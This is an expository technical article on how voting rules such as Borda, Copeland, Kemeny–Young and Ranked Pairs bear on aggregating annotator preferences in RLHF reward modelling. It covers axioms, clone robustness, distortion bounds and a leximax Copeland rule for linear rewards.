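# Copeland and Kemeny–Young voting rules for combining human feedback in RLHF

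## Where a voting rule would enter RLHF, and how the rules work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on text, so that it gives responses people prefer. Annotators compare two or more responses to a prompt and record which they like better. Developers then use those records to train a reward model. This is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, which is higher for the responses annotators tended to pick. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher rewards, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much.

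Developers usually fit the reward model using the Bradley–Terry model, which turns rewards into probabilities. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers x to y is 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. This method treats disagreement as noise around a single true reward, which is reasonable when annotators are judging which of two summaries gets a date wrong. It is much less reasonable when people have what *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calls "legitimate differences of opinion rooted in different values or priorities". Suppose 60% of annotators want a blunt answer to a medical question and 40% want a gentle one. Nobody has made a mistake, but the reward model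 must still score one answer above the other.

When people disagree about which response is better, fitting a reward is a way of settling the disagreement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) places this problem within social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Any procedure that does this is a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one. In an idealised setting, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Copeland and Kemeny–Young start from majorities instead.

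### Three rules, one set of votes

In voting terms, the responses to a prompt are the candidates, the annotators are the voters, and all their rankings together are the profile. All three rules need only the pairwise votes, which are the numbers of annotators who prefer each response in a pair.

The Borda count ranks responses by the total share of pairwise votes each wins against the others. With three responses, this is equivalent to giving a response two points for each annotator who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second and none for each who ranks it last. Copeland ranks responses by how many others each beats by majority, so a win by one vote counts as much as a landslide. For each possible ranking, Kemeny–Young counts how many times an annotator orders a pair of responses the other way, and it picks the ranking with the fewest such disagreements. The search requires much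 more computation as the number of responses grows.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters that shows clearly how the rules differ. Four voters rank the responses A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. Majorities prefer A to B (12–11), B to C (13–10), and C to A (15–8). This is a Condorcet cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three majorities, and there is no Condorcet winner, a response that would beat every other by majority.

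Borda puts C first with 25 points, then B with 24 and A with 20. Copeland gives each response one win, so all three tie. Kemeny–Young returns the ranking B, C, A, with 30 disagreements: 10 from annotators who prefer C to B, 12 from those who prefer A to B and 8 from those who prefer A to C. The next-best ranking, C, A, B, has 32. Every ranking must contradict at least one of the majorities, and B, C, A contradicts only the smallest, A's one-vote win over B.

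Conitzer and colleagues apply Borda, instant runoff and Ranked Pairs to this profile, but not Copeland or Kemeny–Young. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes. Here it eliminates C and then ranks A above B, so its order is A, B, C. Ranked Pairs accepts majorities from the widest margin to the narrowest, skipping any that would complete a cycle, and here it gives the same order as Kemeny–Young. Each of the three responses can therefore win on the same 23 ballots, depending on the rule.

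### What to ask of a rule

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a rule must meet on every profile. Classically, these axioms apply to ordinary elections, in which the rule can output any ranking.

Pareto optimality (PO) requires that if every annotator prefers A to B, the output ranks A above B. Ge and colleagues note that every standard voting method meets it in the classical setting. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires that if one ranking agrees with every pairwise majority, and the rule can output that ranking, it does. Copeland meets PMC because the top response in such a ranking beats all the others, the next beats all but one, and so on. Kemeny–Young meets it because no ranking can contradict fewer votes than one that agrees with the majority on every pair. Majority consistency requires that if more than half of the annotators rank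 a response first, the output ranks it first. Copeland and Kemeny–Young both meet this too, since such a response is a Condorcet winner.

Borda fails both of the majority axioms. Suppose six of ten annotators rank X, Y, Z and the other four rank Y, Z, X. A majority puts X first, and X beats each rival 6–4, but Y wins under Borda with 14 points to X's 12. A defender of Borda could reply that Y is the compromise, because four people rank X last and nobody ranks Y last. Halpern and colleagues likewise describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability, and report the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. Whether Y's win is a defect depends on what one wants from a chatbot when its users disagree.

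A voting rule is separable if, whenever two groups of annotators yield the same ranking, pooling them yields that ranking too. A developer who gets the same ranking from feedback in two countries would expect the combined data to produce it as well. Borda is separable because points add up, and Kemeny–Young is separable because disagreements do, but Copeland is not. For example, the 23 annotators above could be pooled with a second group of six, of whom two rank A, C, B; two rank C, B, A; and two rank B, A, C. The second group's majorities also form a cycle, in the opposite direction, so Copeland gives a three-way tie in each group. Copeland doesn't use the sizes of the majorities within each group, but those sizes determine which response wins each comparison in the pooled data. Among all 29 annotators, B beats both A and C by 15–14, and C beats A by 17–12, so Copeland returns B, C, A.

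The remaining axiom, independence of clones, deals with near-duplicate responses. RLHF researchers have given it the most attention, but it is easier to understand once we know where the votes would come from.

### A jury in place of one annotator

Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit voting rule to RLHF, which they call "reinforcement learning from collective human feedback". They start from a version of RLHF in which one annotator ranks a set of responses to a prompt and the reward model trains on that ranking. In their version, a jury ranks the responses, a function F merges the jurors' rankings into a collective one, and the reward model trains on the collective ranking. They also sketch a variant in which the merging happens later, where a model predicts how different kinds of people would rate a response and a formula combines the predicted ratings. Copeland and Kemeny–Young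 take rankings as input, so they fit naturally into the jury version.

The 23-voter profile shows that the choice of F matters, but Conitzer and colleagues do not recommend Copeland, Kemeny–Young or any other particular rule.

The proposal also requires more data than developers usually collect. In common practice, a model generates a new pair of responses whenever an annotator is ready to compare one, so each response appears in only one comparison, judged by one person. One person's choice is weak evidence of what a majority would prefer, but having nine people judge each pair takes nine times the annotation work.

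### Near-duplicate responses

In the strict sense, two responses are clones if every annotator ranks them next to each other. Independence of clones requires that adding a clone of one response does not change how the other responses fare. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split, 26% for each floor. If the option with the most first places wins, the Indian restaurant is chosen with 48% of the vote.

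When one model writes many responses to a prompt, the sampled set can easily contain five paraphrases of one answer, and the number of paraphrases is largely an accident of sampling. This is why Conitzer and colleagues object to Borda, which in their words "badly violates" independence of clones. In the example of ten annotators above, Z is a clone of Y because everyone ranks it directly beneath Y. X wins 6–4 without Z, but Y wins 14–12 when Z is included. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that however large A's Borda lead over B, adding enough slightly worse clones of B will overturn it, provided at least one voter prefers B to A.

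The majority rules, Copeland and Kemeny–Young, are not immune to this. Suppose the 23 annotators also rank a response A′, and all of them place it directly beneath A. Under Copeland, C now has two wins, over A and A′, and A also has two, over B and A′. B still beats only C. The three-way tie for first becomes a tie between A and C, even though B has lost no votes against either of them.

Changing the Kemeny–Young winner on this profile takes more clones, because the rule counts margins. The ranking B, C, A overrides A's one-vote win over B, while its rival C, A, B overrides B's three-vote win over C. Each added clone of A also beats B by one vote, and the first ranking overrides that win too. With three added clones, the first ranking overrides margins totalling four votes, against three for the second. The totals are then 90 disagreements for B, C and the four As and 89 for C, the As and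 B, so the winner changes from B to C and B drops from first place to last. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) also lists Kemeny's method among the ranking rules that fail the axiom.

Ranked Pairs keeps B first however many copies of A there are. It accepts the unanimous order among the copies, then C's wins over each of them, then B's win over C. Each copy's win over B would then complete a cycle, so the rule skips it. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, names Ranked Pairs, instant runoff and Schulze's method as the notable rules that satisfy the axiom, but notes that Ranked Pairs does so only after a repair to its original definition.

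Clones can damage Copeland and Kemeny–Young only when the majority preferences form a cycle. Without a cycle, both rules return the majority order and rank a clone next to the original. Borda can fail even without a cycle, as it did when X lost despite being a Condorcet winner. Delemazure cites evidence that most real profiles with many voters have a Condorcet winner. If this carries over from elections to judgments of chatbot responses, clones are a far bigger problem for Borda than for the other two rules.

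The guarantee for Ranked Pairs covers only perfect clones, and real paraphrases are rarely perfect clones. An annotator who dislikes a word in one paraphrase may rank a third response between the two. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, Ranked Pairs, instant runoff and Schulze can each give a different result whichever of two near-clones is removed, even if only a tiny fraction of voters ranks another candidate between them. These are worst cases. In data from Scottish elections, figure skating and small deliberating groups, Delemazure found that the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the outcome, especially under the rules that handle perfect clones.

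Another option is to keep Bradley–Terry and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, require that adding a response very close to an existing one barely change any of the learned rewards. They prove that the standard fit does not meet this requirement and that a reweighted one does, as long as annotators' own rewards vary smoothly from one response to the next. Their method treats each response as a point in space, typically a numerical embedding of its text. The weight w(x) of a response is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, and the new loss multiplies the term for each pair by w(x) × w(y). For example, if three responses lie at corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last is added at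 (0.9, 1), the original and the copy have a combined weight of about 0.42, while the weight of (0,0) falls only to 0.34 and that of (1,0) to 0.24.

Procaccia and colleagues tested this on the prompt "Describe Paris", using a language model to write the descriptions and simulate annotators with different tastes for food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward before they added clones, and art had the highest afterward. The reweighted rewards hardly changed. They built the data to expose the problem, and they state that it doesn't show how common clones are in practice.

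The weights depend on the chosen embedding and distance measure, so someone still has to decide when two responses count as close. The repaired method is still a form of Borda because it ranks responses by their average win rate, giving less weight to opponents that are close to many other responses. When the responses are evenly spread, the weights are equal and the method reduces to the ordinary fit, with the same failures on the majority axioms.

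### How far the comparison with elections goes

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that RLHF differs from an election in three ways. An election has a fixed list of candidates, every voter can rank all of them, and the count produces a winner. In RLHF, annotators see only a sample of an endless supply of possible responses, each annotator judges only a few, and the result is a reward function that must score responses nobody has judged.

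Some axioms therefore need rewriting. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity to cover unseen responses and people outside the annotator pool. They doubt that the majority axiom has a clear counterpart, since the aim is no longer to pick a single winner. Ge and colleagues keep the majority axiom by ranking responses by reward and checking which comes first. This works for the responses in the profile but guarantees nothing about others. The jury proposal has the same limitation, because F determines the training data and the reward model then has to generalise from it.

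The table covers the classical setting, and some of its guarantees fail once the reward must be a linear function of a response's features. Ranked Pairs' lack of separability, the one entry not yet explained, follows from a theorem Young proved in 1988. As Boehmer and colleagues recount, Kemeny–Young is the only separable rule that treats all annotators alike and all responses alike, respects unanimity, and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged when the first or last response is removed. Ranked Pairs meets the other conditions, so it cannot be separable.

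| Axiom | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny–Young | Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority consistency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independence of clones | No | No | No | Yes |

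## Bradley–Terry training ranks by Borda count, and majority labels turn it into Copeland

### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

Take one prompt with a fixed set of responses, and let P(x ≻ y) be the share of the annotator population that prefers x to y. Suppose each response can have any reward at all, with no network tying one reward to another. Write σ(t) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−t), which is the Bradley–Terry win probability for a reward gap of t. Training then minimises

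L(r) = −Σ P(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The derivative of this loss with respect to r(x) is Σ [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x ≻ y)], with y running over x's rivals. At a minimum the derivative is zero, so

Σ P(x ≻ y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is x's total win share, which is its Borda score, and the right side is the total that the fitted rewards predict for x. The fit therefore matches every response's total, even when it gets individual comparisons wrong.

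Counting x as tying with itself adds 1/2 to both sides. The right side is then f(r(x)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)), with the sum over all responses z, including x. Because f is the same for every response and strictly increasing, a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Suppose three annotators rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A. A is the first choice of a majority and beats each rival 3–2, so Copeland and Kemeny–Young both return A, B, C. But B's win shares add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, against 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. (Only the gaps matter, so C can sit at zero.)

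| Comparison | Share in the votes | Share the rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit gives B a higher reward than A, even though A beats B head to head, because B beats C unanimously and A beats C only narrowly.

Ernst Zermelo derived the core of this result, that actual and predicted totals match, in 1929 for scoring tournaments. Halpern and colleagues trace several rediscoveries, including one by Bradley and Terry in 1952. They find the closest earlier statement of the ranking result in a 2009 paper by Anderson and co-authors. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the ranking result for RLHF.

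The theorem assumes that the population shares are known, which would require infinitely many comparisons, and that each response's reward can vary independently, whereas a real reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters. It also requires the loss to have a minimum at finite rewards. No such minimum exists if the responses split into an upper and a lower group and nobody ever prefers a lower response to an upper one, because widening the gap between the groups then always reduces the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(x)², which guarantees a single finite minimum. The penalty only adds λt to f(t), so the rewards still follow the Borda order.

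The result also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as its chance of beating a response drawn at random from the source of the comparisons, so beating a common response counts for more. With the same five annotators, A overtakes B if C makes up less than a fifth of the draws.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data, using numbers between 0 and 1 as the options. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 up, its utility was equally likely to be twice the number or zero. Average utility keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda score drops at 0.8 from about 0.9 to about 0.45. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score.

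They also point out that Borda gives annotators a reason to lie. If two of the three annotators who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 1.0 and A would win. Copeland and Kemeny–Young can also reward lying, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every deterministic, non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners can be manipulated this way.

### Replacing vote shares with majority labels

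The derivation works just as well if the numbers P(x ≻ y) are not vote shares. Set each one to 1 if a majority prefers x to y and to 0 otherwise, and the left side of the balance equation becomes the number of rivals x beats, which is its Copeland score. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this method "Copeland RLHF". Its loss is

L(r) = −Σ 1[P(x ≻ y) > 1/2] log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

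where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In practice, several annotators would judge each pair and the developer would keep only the majority's verdict. The rest of the training code could stay as it is.

If every annotator ranks every response, this method satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency, PMC and Condorcet consistency, which requires ranking a Condorcet winner first (their Theorem 3.4). Pareto optimality holds because if everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and every response that y beats.

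The proof by Xiao and colleagues has a gap. It sets the derivative of the loss to zero without addressing whether a solution exists. On the five-annotator profile, A has two majority wins, so the balance equation requires σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = 2. Both terms are below 1 for any finite rewards, so the equation has no solution and training would push the rewards apart forever. The same happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner, which includes every case where the majorities contain no cycle. The theorem's three majority axioms all concern profiles with a Condorcet winner, so they apply only where the loss has no minimum.

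Adding the penalty on large rewards makes the theorem hold again, but the size of the reward gaps then depends on the penalty. For the same votes, the rewards for A, B and C are 1.76, 0 and −1.76 with λ = 0.1, and 3.39, 0 and −3.39 with λ = 0.01.

These gaps affect the final model. In Halpern and colleagues' ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. With β = 1, A's probability grows relative to B's by a factor of about 6 under the larger penalty and about 30 under the smaller one. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, B's probability grows relative to A's by a factor of only about 1.4. A developer who switches to majority labels would therefore also have to retune β.

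A developer could also apply the voting rule after training, as Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest. The model would learn to predict pairwise vote shares, and the developer would apply Borda, Copeland or Kemeny–Young to the predictions and could change the rule without retraining. This keeps the margins, which majority labels discard before training.

### One label per pair

Developers may already use Copeland without meaning to, depending on how they label, and the published accounts of this conflict. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments take a majority vote before fitting, which would make them Copeland systems. They cite a range of papers, including work from OpenAI and Anthropic, but do not describe any company's procedure. Xiao and colleagues instead assume one annotator per comparison because of cost. They quote OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which annotators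 received between four and nine responses to rank. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the election has a single voter, and Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young all return that voter's ranking.

Xiao and colleagues analyse a looser arrangement in which exactly one annotator judges each pair, but the annotator may differ between pairs. Every share is then 0 or 1, so the standard loss and the Copeland loss are identical. They conclude (Theorem 3.3) that ordinary reward modelling satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency under this arrangement, and offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice.

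The guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which can differ from what most people prefer. Suppose a large population splits 60–40 between the two rankings in the example, and a different random annotator judges each pair. B always beats C, and A beats each of the others with probability 0.6. The labels make B, the Borda winner, the overall winner 40% of the time, and A, which most people rank first, only 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle.

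Adding more prompts doesn't reduce the problem. The loss is a sum over individual labels, so a reward model that scores thousands of similar prompts with the same parameters is in effect fitting the average label. That average is the population share, so the model ranks by Borda count again. Theorem 3.3 avoids this only because it treats each prompt separately and gives every response its own free reward, so it is a weak explanation of RLHF's success.

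Taking the majority label from a small group of annotators only partly fixes this. If three random annotators judge each pair, their majority label matches a 60–40 population majority 65% of the time. Averaged over many prompts with the same split, A's win shares total 1.30 and B's total 1.35, so B still comes first. With five annotators the label matches 68% of the time, and A moves ahead by 1.37 to 1.32. Majority labels therefore turn Borda into Copeland only gradually as annotators are added, and a closer split would need more of them. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many more annotators.

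### What the margins are worth

B has a good case for winning as the compromise, as Y did in the earlier ten-annotator example. With majority labels, B's 5–0 win over C counts the same as A's 3–2 win over B, which discards the information that favours B.

Xiao and colleagues themselves argue that a model that always produces the majority's favourite response ignores the minority. They propose training towards a mixture instead, and suggest approximating it by each response's share of first choices. If three of five annotators prefer response A and two prefer B, the model would produce A 60% of the time and B 40%.

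Vote shares are still a poor guide to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they omit it, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. Copeland and Kemeny–Young would also favour omitting it, because they and Borda count all follow the majority when there are only two options.

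Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. In their model, each annotator has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η measures how closely choices track utility. At η = 10, an annotator picks the response with higher utility 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and 99% of the time when they differ by 0.5. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility any choice could achieve divided by the average utility of the rule's choice, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons.

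Some loss is unavoidable. With η = 10, suppose 4.8% of annotators give response *a* a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the rest give *a* a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50, because the few people who care a lot balance the many who barely care. Response *a* has five times the average utility of any other, but the vote shares don't identify it. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that when each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. With more comparisons per person, the same lower bound applies to any rule that gives little or no weight to a response that loses to every other, including Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young.

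For Borda, Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion lies between about η and about η²/4 when η is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves an upper bound of η(1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η) for both Borda and Copeland, which is very close to η once η exceeds 5. This improves on the earlier Borda bound when η is above about 4. At η = 10, the new bound is about 10 and the earlier one is about 25. The paper also shows that Copeland's distortion can get close to η, because the rule discards the margins. By this measure there is no reason to prefer either rule, and the paper's list of bounds doesn't include Kemeny–Young.

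However, their results count against the first-choice mixture. Producing each response with probability equal to the share of annotators who rank it first is the same as picking an annotator at random and producing their favourite, and the distortion of that rule grows linearly with the number of responses.

The comparison changes if annotators and responses are points in a shared space and people prefer responses closer to them. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) gives a bound on Copeland's distortion in this setting that does not grow with the number of responses, and Alipour and Goyal report that Copeland does significantly better than Borda there. It is an open question whether tastes in chatbot responses fit into such a space, since two people who share a taste in jokes may want very different medical advice.

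### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The rule that reaches the η/2 floor, the maximal lottery, picks a response at random from a particular probability distribution. Imagine a game in which two players each name a response, and each player's payoff is the margin by which annotators prefer that player's response to the opponent's. A player who draws from a maximal lottery never loses on average, whatever the opponent names. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so it always picks A in the five-annotator profile.

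When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery randomises among the alternatives in it. On the 23-voter profile where A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, it picks B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11, whereas Borda ranks C first. Randomising helps make the η/2 bound possible. Alipour and Goyal prove that any deterministic rule that uses only rounded margins, including Copeland, has a distortion of at least about 5η/8 when η is large.

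Munos et al. proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which applies the same idea to whole language models. It trains a model so that its responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival model. It doesn't need a reward model that places every response on a single scale, so cyclic preferences cause no contradiction. Halpern et al. explain that practical versions approach this target through self-play, in which the model competes against versions of itself.

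Nash learning's advantage over standard RLHF is much larger when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its distortion bound of about η/2, measured against the best model that moves no further from the original than it does, while the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially in η.

Their construction has three responses and sets η = 10. 99.9% of annotators give c a utility of 1, a 0.1 and b 0, while the remaining 0.1% give b 1 and the others 0. The average utility of a is then about 100 times that of b, and annotators choose a over b 73% of the time. But because of the 0.1%, b beats c slightly more often than a does, 0.10% of the time against 0.06%. If c appears 2,000 times as often as a or b in the comparison data, those rare wins decide the Borda scores, and b gets a higher reward than a.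 If the original model also almost never produces c, and the penalty stops training from changing that, RLHF is effectively choosing between a and b, and it picks b.

Majority labels would fix this example, because a beats b and both lose to c. This one case doesn't establish a general guarantee for Copeland under the penalty, and neither Gölz and colleagues nor Alipour and Goyal provide one.

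## A Copeland rule for linear reward models

Fitting rewards to majority labels implements Copeland only if each response's reward can be set independently. In a real reward model, changing one response's reward changes others too. Ge and colleagues study a simple version of this constraint, called linear social choice. Each response has a feature vector x of d numbers. Its reward is the dot product θ · x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, where the parameter vector θ sets the weight on each feature. Every annotator has a private parameter vector and ranks the responses by the rewards it gives. The voting rule receives only these rankings, and its output must be feasible, meaning that some linear reward produces it.

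Developers build some reward models by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, using that layer's inputs as features, and training a new linear layer on them. Halpern and colleagues caution that developers often train the features too, and they describe the linear model as a convenient special case.

The constraint can rule out most rankings. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three responses and a single feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If the feature is length, a positive weight puts the longest response first and a negative weight puts the shortest first. Only two of the six possible rankings are feasible, and neither puts the medium-length response first.

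### A majority winner that no linear reward can rank first

Ge and colleagues give an example with seven responses, each scored on three features, which could be detail, warmth and humour. Six of the responses have a nonzero score on only one feature: e1 = (1, 0, 0), e2 = (0, 1, 0), e3 = (0, 0, 1), and their negatives −e1, −e2 and −e3. The seventh, a*, scores 1/4 on every feature. Each of the three annotators cares mostly about one feature.

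| Annotator | Parameter vector | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2, 0.1) | e1, a*, e2, e3, −e3, −e2, −e1 |
| 2 | (0.2, 1, 0.1) | e2, a*, e1, e3, −e3, −e1, −e2 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1, 1) | e3, a*, e1, e2, −e2, −e1, −e3 |

Everyone ranks a* second, each behind a different favourite, so a* beats each favourite 2–1 and is the Condorcet winner. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and Copeland would return a*, e1, e2, e3, −e3, −e2, −e1.

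No linear reward can produce that ranking. The reward of a* is (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4, which is at most three quarters of the largest absolute value among the coordinates of θ. One of the other six responses has a reward equal to that largest value, so a* cannot come first. PMC does not apply because the majority ranking is not feasible.

### How fitting a loss can reverse a unanimous preference

Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues shows that a linear reward fitted by minimising a loss can violate both PO and PMC, even when a linear reward could have produced the majority ranking. The theorem covers every loss that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, provided the loss on a pair is not at its minimum when the two rewards are equal. This includes the Bradley–Terry, hinge and exponential losses.

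The proof starts with three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c, and the minority ranks them in reverse. The proof then adds a near-copy of each. The copies a′ and b′ lie a small distance ε to the left of the originals, and c′ is at (−ε, δε), where δ is between 0 and 1. The majority's full ranking is a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the minority's is c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The only pair both groups rank the same way is c′ and c, with c′ preferred.

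With three annotators, two of them in the majority, and ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the Bradley–Terry fit gives θ ≈ (0.42, 0.09).

| Response | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.04 |

The fitted reward ranks c above c′, although all three annotators prefer c′ to c. It also violates PMC, because two of the three share a feasible ranking and the fitted reward gives a different one.

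To rank c′ above c, θ₂ would have to be more than twice θ₁. The reward gap between b and c (θ₁ + θ₂) would then be more than three times the gap between a and b (θ₁). But the annotators split 2–1 on both pairs, so the loss is lower when the two gaps are similar. The unanimous comparison favours a larger θ₂, but c′ and c are so close together that even a big change in θ barely alters the predicted vote between them.

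Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement limits the size of θ. Comparisons have the most influence over θ when they point in common directions or involve responses with very different features. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that four responses are enough to produce the failure. Three responses that don't lie on a line are not enough, because a linear reward can create any gaps between them.

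The published proof of Theorem 3.1 contains an error, which Nasipuri and colleagues describe as correctable. The proof uses (1, 1) as the majority's parameter vector, but this gives c′ a reward of −(1 − δ)ε, which is below c's reward of 0. Using (δ/2, 1) instead repairs the proof, because the reward of c′ becomes δε/2 and the other responses stay in the required order.

A single bad profile is enough to prove a theorem like this, so the theorem doesn't show how often real reward models reverse a unanimous preference. Unanimous agreement also becomes rarer as the number of annotators grows, so Hollender and Kraiczy consider PO more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better on all three should get the higher reward.

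### Majority labels restore PMC but not PO

Ge and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.6 that fitting the linear reward to majority labels restores PMC. If the majority ranking is feasible, some θ produces it, and scaling up that θ brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one majority pair wrong, which keeps the loss above a fixed level. No finite θ reaches the lowest value, but the theorem only requires the output to be a ranking whose loss can get arbitrarily close to it. This definition avoids the gap in the proof by Xiao and colleagues.

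Majority labels also guarantee PO when rewards are free, but not when they are linear. Theorem 3.7 shows that, with linear rewards, no other rule based only on the direction of each majority can guarantee it either. The proof extends the seven-response example to four features, with responses at the eight signed unit vectors, a central response at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) and five annotators. The central response beats every other by majority, but again no linear reward can rank it first, so the rule must rank another response above it.

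Suppose the rule puts e1 above the central response. In one of the paper's profiles, two of the five annotators rank e1 first, so this is a defensible compromise. In another profile with the same majorities, all five annotators prefer the central response to e1, so the same output violates PO. Ge and colleagues construct a profile of the second kind for every response the rule might put above the central one. A rule must take into account which majorities are unanimous to avoid this violation.

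### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Ge and colleagues add this information to Copeland in a rule they call leximax Copeland subject to PO. It has four steps:

1. Compute each response's Copeland score.
2. List every pair on which all the annotators agree. The final ranking must respect all of these preferences.
3. For first place, try the responses in descending order of Copeland score. Choose the first one that some linear reward can rank first while respecting the unanimous preferences.
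4. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way from the remaining responses, and continue to the last place.

Each test in steps 3 and 4 is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The task is to find a θ that satisfies θ · (x − y) ≥ 1 for every pair in which x must rank above y. Requiring a gap of 1 does not rule out any ranking, because any θ that gives the right order can be scaled up until every gap is at least 1.

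In the seven-response example, the Copeland scores are 6 for a*, 5 for e1, 4 for e2, 3 for e3, 2 for −e3, 1 for −e2 and 0 for −e1. All three annotators rank a*, e1, e2 and e3 above the three negative responses, which requires every coordinate of θ to be positive. No linear reward can rank a* first, so the rule places e1 first, which is possible with θ = (1, 0.2, 0.1), for example. The rule then reconsiders a* and places it second, which the same θ allows. The remaining places go to e2, e3, −e3, −e2 and −e1, in that order.

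The result is the first annotator's ranking. It contradicts only one majority preference, the 2–1 preference for a* over e1, and every linear reward must contradict at least one.

Theorem 4.3 gives the rule four guarantees:

- **Pareto optimality** holds because the rule considers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences.
- **PMC** holds because a feasible majority ranking is also the Copeland ranking, and the rule returns the Copeland ranking whenever it can.
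- **Majority consistency** holds because a response that most annotators rank first has the highest Copeland score, and those annotators' own linear rewards show that it can come first.
- **Winner monotonicity** means that if the top response moves up in an annotator's ranking, it stays on top. The move cannot raise a rival's Copeland score or make it possible to rank first a rival that the rule previously had to reject.

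A Condorcet winner can still fail to rank first, as a* did, but only when no linear reward consistent with the unanimous preferences ranks it first.

Like ordinary Copeland, the rule is not separable. If the responses are unit vectors in as many dimensions as there are responses, every ranking is feasible and the two rules coincide. The earlier example with 29 annotators then applies if ties are broken alphabetically. Ge and colleagues also construct a counterexample that doesn't depend on tie-breaking. Their linear version of Kemeny–Young is separable but violates PO.

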